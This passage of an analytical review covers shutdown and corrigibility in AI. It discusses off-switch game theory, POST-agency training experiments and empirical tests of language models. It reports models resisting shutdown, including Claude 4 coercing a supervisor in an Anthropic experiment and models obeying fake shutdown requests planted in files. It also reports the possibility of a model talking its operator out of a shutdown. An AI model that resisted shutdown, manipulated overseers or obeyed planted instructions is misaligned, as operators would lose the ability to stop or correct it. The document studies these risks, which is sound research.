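Rob still satisfies the theorem about free information, because the theorem gives it an incentive to hear Alice's answer but not to obey it. If her answers are wrong 2 per cent of the time, Rob would book the hotel even after she said no. It would think there was only about a 16 per cent chance that her answer was wrong, but she would gain 45 units on average from the booking if it was and lose only 5 if it wasn't.

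Neth accepts that a robot with good reason to distrust an answer ought to ignore it if the robot's initial probabilities are sensible, but objects that nobody can guarantee they will be. The off-switch game was attractive because designers wouldn't have to specify people's preferences correctly. If they instead have to specify the right probabilities over those preferences, the problem may be just as hard.

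The hotel example makes deference look more fragile than it would be in many dangerous situations, because Rob has so little to gain by asking. If bad bookings lost Alice 200 units on average instead of 5, booking without asking would be worth 20.5, and Rob would ask unless her answers were wrong more than about 33 per cent of the time. But larger potential losses only lead Rob to ask if it recognises the danger. It may not ask about a drastic plan, such as a remedy for climate change that permanently turns the sky orange, if it is confident that the plan is safe. Neth adds that one such failure could be irreversible.

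Thorstad relies on the off-switch game when he argues that a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on could be catastrophic. Neth's objections show that this evidence doesn't guarantee that the machine will obey, but Thorstad doesn't need a guarantee. He disputes the claim that it is difficult to build a machine that would stop before an existential catastrophe, and a request can have a large effect when such a catastrophe is at stake.

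For example, suppose a plan is worth 10 if it is harmless, −1,000 if it is catastrophic, and 0 if the machine shuts down. People would ask the machine to stop in 99 per cent of the catastrophic cases and 5 per cent of the harmless ones. If the machine initially assigns catastrophe a probability of 1 in 1,000, a request to stop raises this to about 1.9 per cent. The expected value of carrying on is then about −9.6, so the machine stops. But if the initial probability is 1 in 100,000, the expected value of carrying on is still about 9.8 after the request, so the machine continues.

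Thorstad's argument holds up against Neth's objections only if the machine starts with reasonable beliefs about what could go wrong. Carey's faulty machine wouldn't stop, because it can't recognise the loss as a loss. Thorstad's separate suggestion that a machine might care about respecting people's requests doesn't depend on the off-switch game, so these objections don't affect it.

### Uncertainty, incomparable options and infinite gaps

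Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that safe machines need three features, two of which conflict with standard expected utility theory.

Their argument for uncertainty uses an extension of the original game in which the robot learns what a person values from examples of the person's choices, which may include mistakes. If the robot keeps only its best estimate of the person's utility function, it never has a reason to defer to someone who makes mistakes. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy preferences each, a robot using a single estimate never deferred, while robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did.

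The second feature is the ability to represent a person who can't compare two options. Someone might care about both price and quality, for example, but have no fixed way to trade one against the other. If an interviewer forces this person to choose, the answer may vary from day to day. The robot will then mistake a reasonable person for an unreliable one, and if it also has no uncertainty about what the person values, it will stop deferring. Benavoli and colleagues therefore want people to be able to say that two options are incomparable. They criticise current methods of training language models on human preferences for usually forcing a choice.

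Here the incompleteness starts in the person's preferences, whereas in Thornley's proposal the machine itself has no preference between histories of different lengths. The robot inherits the incompleteness because it is trying to maximise what the person values, so it may also be unable to rank acting, waiting and switching off. The argument shows that forcing people to choose can weaken a robot's reason to defer, but not that deference always requires incomplete preferences, because a robot that is uncertain enough may defer without them.

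The third feature concerns shutdown orders. Benavoli and colleagues assume that the value of following an order doesn't depend on the task, which lets them add the two values. The machine gets the value of its task, plus a bonus γ if it is on or off as the person wants. If a task is worth between 0 and 10 units, a bonus of 11 ensures that the machine won't disobey an order for the sake of one task. But over many tasks the gains from disobeying can exceed any finite bonus, just as the chess robot's wins could exceed a fixed penalty for defiance.

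Benavoli and colleagues use a lexicographic utility, which compares options first by whether they follow the order and considers the task only when they tie, so no amount of useful work can make up for disobedience. An infinite bonus for obedience would also make the machine obey, but good and bad ways of doing its job would then score the same, because infinity plus 8 is no larger than infinity plus 3.

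The infinite gap is necessary only if the value of the tasks has no upper limit, and Nayebi's design avoids it by setting one. With an infinite gap, if one plan has a one in a billion chance of making the machine miss an order and another has half that chance, the machine must choose the second plan, however much worse that plan is at everything else.

Benavoli and colleagues recognise this problem for rules such as "do not kill", which might stop a robot from ever driving a car. They think shutdown is more manageable because the instruction is clear and designers can prepare for its consequences. They seem right that the instruction is clear, but a machine that plans far ahead could still find many small ways to make its obedience more certain.

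The model also takes the person's order as given. The lexicographic utility makes the machine obey an order but doesn't stop it from influencing which order it gets. Suppose the machine could talk the person out of ordering a shutdown, and its work would be worth 10 if it kept running and 0 if it didn't. It would get the bonus for obeying in either case, so it would choose based on the value of the work and try to talk the person out of the shutdown.

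Being uncertain about what people value doesn't violate any of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Allowing incomparable options violates completeness, and lexicographic utilities, which make some differences in value infinitely larger than others, violate continuity. For example, the machine prefers obeying an order and doing 10 units of work to obeying and doing none, and prefers either to disobeying and doing 1,000. Continuity requires some mixture of the first and third options to be exactly as good as the second, but any chance of disobeying makes the mixture worse. Benavoli and colleagues also list independence among the assumptions they relax, although neither incomparable options nor lexicographic utilities require this. No single utility function with ordinary numbers can represent the preferences of a machine with all three features, so it wouldn't be an expected utility maximiser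 in the standard sense.

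## Experiments with trained agents and language models

Experiments can show how trained systems behave but not what expected utility theory implies, so they bear mainly on the practical reading of the claim, which is about the systems people build. A language model that resists shutdown might have worked out that staying on would help it achieve a goal, but it might also be following an instruction to finish its task, imitating something in its training data, or misunderstanding what someone wants. A model that shuts down when asked doesn't refute Omohundro's argument, which covers only agents that would achieve their goals better if they kept running.

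### Training an agent not to care how long it runs

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) develops Thornley's proposal to give agents preferences only between histories of the same length. In the paper, an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it sometimes chooses one and sometimes the other. When an agent with only same-length preferences can choose exactly how long to run, it picks a length at random and then the best history of that length.

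Thornley argues that an agent that chooses at random between long and short histories would not also resist shutdown at random, because a competent agent in the real world is never certain how long it will run. Resisting makes a long history more likely but doesn't guarantee one, so the agent is choosing between two lotteries over the same lengths. He compares it to a customer who spins a wheel for a free ice cream and has no preference between the flavours. The customer wouldn't pay a dollar to bias the wheel, and an agent with no preference between lengths won't give up anything to make one of them more likely.

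In Thornley's example, an agent cares only about making paperclips, and resisting shutdown takes time in which it could have made one.

| | Paperclips if it runs for one step | Paperclips if it runs for two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown. Thornley's agent allows shutdown because, however long it runs, it makes one more paperclip by not resisting. This argument holds only if resisting takes time or effort, since otherwise the agent would have no reason to avoid it.

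In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2025), Thornley and four co-authors introduced a reward for training agents to behave this way. The agent moves around a grid collecting coins until it shuts down, and can delay shutdown by pressing a button. It plays the same grid many times in a row. In game number *i*, a coin of value *c* earns

λ^(*n* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*.

Here *n* is the number of earlier games in which the agent chose the same length, *k* is the number of lengths available, *m* is the most the agent could collect in a game of that length, and λ is a number between 0 and 1.

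Suppose λ is 0.8, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the short game twice. In the third game, collecting everything available earns 0.8 if it chooses the short game again and 1.25 if it chooses the long one. If it had chosen each length once, either choice would earn 1. The games look identical to the agent, so it can't deliberately alternate between lengths. It does best by choosing each length half the time and collecting as much as it can in both.

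Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, used this reward to train neural networks and tested them on grids they hadn't seen before. They scored the agents on two measures:

- Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, counting only what is available in a game of the length it chose.
- Neutrality is the entropy of its choice of length, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each length. With two lengths, it is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, about 0.47 if it chooses one of them 90 per cent of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one.

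PPO and A2C are two standard training algorithms.

| Training | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward, PPO | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| Ordinary reward, A2C | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| New reward, PPO | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| New reward, A2C | 0.742 | 0.769 |

Surprisingly, the new reward also improved usefulness on new grids, although agents with the ordinary reward did better on the training grids. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random stops an agent from relying too much on details of the grids it trained on. Neutrality was still far from perfect. With two lengths, an agent would score 0.75 by choosing one of them about 79 per cent of the time.

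### From coins to language models

Choosing randomly between lengths matters only if it makes an agent less willing to interfere with shutdown. Cullen and colleagues tested this by giving a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, scenarios in which it could earn more by influencing a human overseer. It chose to do so in 91 per cent of scenarios with the ordinary reward and in 47 per cent with the new reward.

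An updated version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* describes training two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on choices between short and long tasks. The models were then given 500 problems like Thornley's paperclip example, in which delaying shutdown always raised the expected score but lowered the score for any given length. Their training hadn't included problems involving chance.

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
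|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of delaying shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of problems where delaying was the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

How reassuring this is depends on how the model selects its answers. If it always gives its most likely answer, it will almost never delay shutdown. If it samples answers according to their probabilities and has a 30 per cent chance of delaying shutdown each time, it has about a 97 per cent chance of doing so at least once in ten opportunities.

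The team also checked whether the models had simply become reluctant to touch anything to do with shutdown. As Thornley's theory predicts, Qwen favoured delaying shutdown when this improved its score for every length, and was close to indifferent when delaying did not affect its score. Llama was reluctant to delay it in both cases, so it seems to have learned something cruder than Thornley intended.

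Someone in the discussion of the updated paper asked about an agent that builds other agents. A defender of the proposal conceded that an agent with preferences only between histories of the same length would still build helpers if doing so looked worthwhile for every length. The defender's main reply is that exact copies would also lack preferences between histories of different lengths, and so would also be safe to shut down. Building a capable helper without this feature would probably require a separate training process, which people could notice more easily. The agent also wouldn't give up anything to hide its helpers if its only reason for secrecy was to avoid an early shutdown.

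### Does the agent give up too much?

Thorstad compares these agents to someone who argues that you shouldn't pay taxes because, whether or not you are going to be jailed, you would rather have kept the money. This person ignores that paying makes jail less likely. In Thorstad's view, Thornley's agent makes the same mistake by ignoring its ability to run for longer.

In one of the grids, the agent can collect a coin worth 2 before its normal shutdown, or press the delay button and collect one worth 4. An agent that always presses the button gets 4, while a perfectly neutral agent gets 3 on average. If the larger coin were worth 100, the neutral agent would average 51. It would still score 1 for usefulness, because it always collects the best coin available for the episode length it chose. With two possible lengths, it averages at least half of the maximum, but with ten, it might average little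 more than a tenth.

Thornley had already answered a similar comparison, in which someone demands $10 to protect your car. Whether or not your windscreen is going to be smashed, you would rather not pay. You should still pay, because you would rather lose $10 than have your windscreen smashed. Thornley's agent doesn't prefer a longer history to a shorter one, so it isn't making a mistake by its own standards.

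This defends the agent's rationality, but Thorstad's main objection is that the agent is less useful to the people who use it. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. They rely on Thornley's argument that when outcomes are uncertain, the agent behaves like an expected utility maximiser convinced that it can't affect how long it runs. Such an agent needn't pick a length at random, and it can still work hard in whatever time it gets. They plan to test how useful the agent is, which these experiments don't show.

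Even if Thornley is right, the agent may neglect its own upkeep. Suppose a delivery robot could spend an hour recharging and then work for another day. If running out of power counts as shutdown, the robot won't recharge, because for any given length of history it would make more deliveries by working during that hour. Designers could instead define a history as ending only when an operator shuts the robot down. Running out of power would then lead to a long history with few deliveries, which the robot would want to avoid. But designers would also have to decide correctly whether each other way the robot might stop working counts as shutdown.

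### When a step towards the goal becomes the goal

Training can also produce an agent that stays on when its designers want it to shut down. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* gives a mathematical account of how this could happen. People often train machines by choosing between examples of behaviour, and an algorithm infers a reward function from their choices. But someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables and want to be healthy. An algorithm that doesn't distinguish the means from the end will reward the machine for vegetables as if they were the goal.

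Suppose an agent waits about 100 steps for an opportunity, spends one step preparing at a loss of 1 unit, then achieves its goal for a reward of 20 and starts waiting again. Repeating this cycle earns 19 units every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step. Suppose the learned reward function mistakenly gives the agent 1 unit for preparing. Under that function, preparing forever earns 1 per step, while repeating the cycle earns about 0.21. Under the true reward function, preparing forever loses 1 unit per step, the worst possible result.

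The mistake does so much damage because the agent can rarely return to the goal but can repeat the preparation indefinitely. Shutdown is an extreme case because an agent can reach it only once, so an agent rewarded for each step towards it may never shut down.

The paper presents this as a thought experiment. Its closest real example is an agent that Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained to play Montezuma's Revenge in 2018. The player must climb a ladder to reach a key, which completes the level. The learned reward function rewarded the agent for getting close to the key, so the agent stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely.

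The paper describes the machine that never finishes shutting down as treating self-preservation as an end in itself. That doesn't seem quite right, because the machine stays on to collect more reward for preparing to shut down. It therefore fits Omohundro's argument fairly well, except that the designers wanted it to shut down.

### Interrupting a language model at work

In most tests of language models, researchers give a model a task, tell it to stop, and record what it does. They don't give it a new utility function. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026) describes a way to turn any recorded task into such a test by cutting the record off at some point, inserting a request to shut down, and asking a model to continue.

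The experiment used 50 tasks from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix software faults; Terminal-Bench 2, in which they work by typing commands; and SWE-chat, which contains recorded conversations between software developers and AI assistants. Seven models each faced six kinds of request at ten points in every task, or 63,000 tests in total. A model could check a digital signature to find out whether the request came from its operator. It could then stop, postpone stopping, refuse, or carry on working.

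The models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. In another set of tests, Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check. They also hid fake shutdown requests in files the models had to read, to see which models would wrongly obey them.

| Model | Didn't comply, with signature check | Didn't comply, without it | Fake requests obeyed |
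|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

All these figures come from Terminal-Bench. They suggest that much of the apparent resistance was caution about who was asking. Fable 5 kept working in nearly a quarter of the tests where it could not check the request's signature, but always complied when it could. If it had placed a high value on staying on, being able to confirm the request should have made little difference. Gemini usually complied with real requests but also obeyed most of the fake ones. A model can therefore show a low rate of resistance because it obeys any request to stop, real or fake.

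Caution doesn't explain every failure, because about 61 per cent of those on SWE-chat came after the model had checked the signature and found it genuine. These amount to less than 1 per cent of all SWE-chat tests. Some look like confusion, because the model agreed to stop but selected the option to postpone. In others, the model gave priority to the task. Kimi, for example, confirmed that one request was genuine but postponed shutdown because it had not yet submitted a finished repair. When warned in another request that it had nearly used up its budget, Kimi decided to work faster.

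On all three collections, the models were least likely to resist when the request said that someone had cancelled the task. On SWE-chat, they failed to comply with 0.3 per cent of cancellations and 2.7 per cent of plain instructions to stop. A cancellation would give a model that cared only about finishing its task much less reason to resist, because nobody wanted the result any more, but it would make no difference to a model that valued running for its own sake. This favours the explanation that the models resisted in order to finish the task, although the wording of the requests also differed in other ways.

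The timing is harder to interpret. On SWE-bench, failures rose from 0.3 per cent near the start of the record to 1.2 per cent near the end, and the models' responses more often described the task as nearly finished. On Terminal-Bench, failures were most common around the middle and fell towards the end. Qwen's rate on that benchmark fell from 21.6 to 2.9 per cent, mainly because its responses less often treated the requests as suspicious.

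The reasons models give may not be what caused their behaviour. On SWE-bench, more than half of the failures came with no stated reason. The models may also have recognised that they were being tested. Biyani and colleagues asked two other language models to estimate the probability that each record came from an evaluation. For the SWE-chat records, the average estimate rose from 0.43 before the shutdown request to 0.79 after it. For the other two collections, it was above 0.9 throughout.

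Biyani and colleagues also point out that they tested only what a model does once a request arrives. A model that had persuaded its operator never to make the request would get a perfect score. Thornley's theorems are largely about this kind of interference, so low rates in these tests don't show that a model lacks an incentive to influence its shutdown button. The tests also cover only goals from the model's instructions, not goals it may have picked up in training.

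### Thirteen models and a list of mathematics problems

An earlier experiment did let models interfere with shutdown. Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research asked thirteen language models to solve a series of mathematics problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

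According to Thorstad's summary, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time when nobody had told them to allow it. He finds this unsurprising, since they had a task to complete and nothing indicated that shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 per cent for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time when told to allow shutdown even if this interfered with its task. Its rate fell to 2 per cent only when it was told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

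In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda investigated why this happened. They ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro with a stricter standard. They counted the model as complying only if it immediately took the step that would shut it down, so even looking around first was a failure.

| What the model was told | Complied |
|---|---|
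| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| Allow shutdown if a warning appears | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shut down after submitting the answers | 100% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 attempts. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time, over 500 attempts each, with the clearer instructions and when shutdown came after the task. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the original instructions left the models unsure whether to finish the problems or accept shutdown. They don't rule out a mild preference for survival, but think this experiment is a poor way to look for one.

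Gemini's written reasoning supports their explanation. In 89 per cent of the attempts where it was instructed to allow shutdown but didn't comply, the reasoning included speculation that the warning might be part of the challenge. One of the researchers compares this to an escape room, where a player told that taking the key will end the game might reasonably treat the announcement as another puzzle.

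Some versions of the clearer instructions work better than others. Schlatter and colleagues had also tried clarifying their instructions, but some resistance remained. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried those instructions in their own test and found them less effective than their own. Small changes in wording have large effects. This is worrying because an operator may not know which wording will work until a model gets it wrong.

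### Instrumental reasoning or following instructions?

In the discussion of the Google DeepMind post, a critic argued that the models avoided shutdown because it would stop them from finishing their task, as instrumental convergence predicts, and not because their instructions were ambiguous. On this view, clearer instructions would have worked by giving the models a higher priority than solving the problems, and their success would not show that the reasoning behind the resistance had gone away.

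One of the researchers replied that a goal a model gets from its instructions is different from one it keeps across situations. If resistance comes from the instructions, better instructions can remove it. The critic answered that this makes little difference if people keep giving models new goals, because almost every goal would give a model a reason to stay on. They disagreed mainly about whether people will be able to add reliable limits to those goals in plain language.

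The shutdown inequality fits the results surprisingly well. Before the model submits its answers, it does better at its task by running than by being off, so it has a reason to resist shutdown. After it submits them, shutdown makes little difference to the task, so the model accepts it. If the model gives enough weight to an instruction that shutdown has priority, it loses more by resisting than it gains.

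But a model that followed the most prominent instruction would behave the same way without comparing any values. Researchers could tell the two apart by keeping the instructions fixed and changing what the model would gain, for example by telling it that another model will solve the remaining problems equally well. A model reasoning about how to get the problems solved should then stop resisting, while one that had only learned to keep working might keep resisting. The test in which a newer model replaced Gemini can't distinguish them, because Gemini was already complying every time.

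It is also difficult to rule out that models resist shutdown because they are imitating fiction. Thorstad describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down, and tried to coerce the supervisor into cancelling the plan. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post cited the same research as apparent evidence that models resist shutdown even without a specific goal. If so, an assigned task can't fully explain the resistance. But the emails also resemble the plot of a thriller, and a model trained on a lot of fiction might continue that plot without valuing its own survival. Such behaviour could still harm a real supervisor.

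Another commenter suggested giving a model a goal through further training, instead of in its instructions, and then testing whether it resisted shutdown. One of the Google DeepMind researchers expected stronger resistance in that case. This experiment would be closer to what Krakovna and Kramar modelled, because the goal would come from training and the operator couldn't remove it by editing the instructions.

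### Do consistent choices matter?

Omohundro's argument would be more relevant to language models if their choices fitted a stable utility function. The tests in the updated *Towards Shutdownable Agents* give a little evidence on this. Delaying shutdown always had the higher expected score, so a model that maximised expected score would have chosen it every time. Before the new training, the average probability of choosing to delay shutdown was 62 per cent for Qwen and 42 per cent for Llama. These models weren't reliably maximising expected score, although their choices may have reflected preferences about something else in the problems.

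Stronger evidence of consistency would support the prediction that real systems come close to maximising expected utility, but it wouldn't show whether they resist shutdown. For example, Grok 4's behaviour in the mathematics test could be perfectly consistent if the model valued finishing its task more than obeying an ordinary instruction but less than obeying one with absolute priority. Its operators would still have to find out which instructions it treated as having absolute priority.
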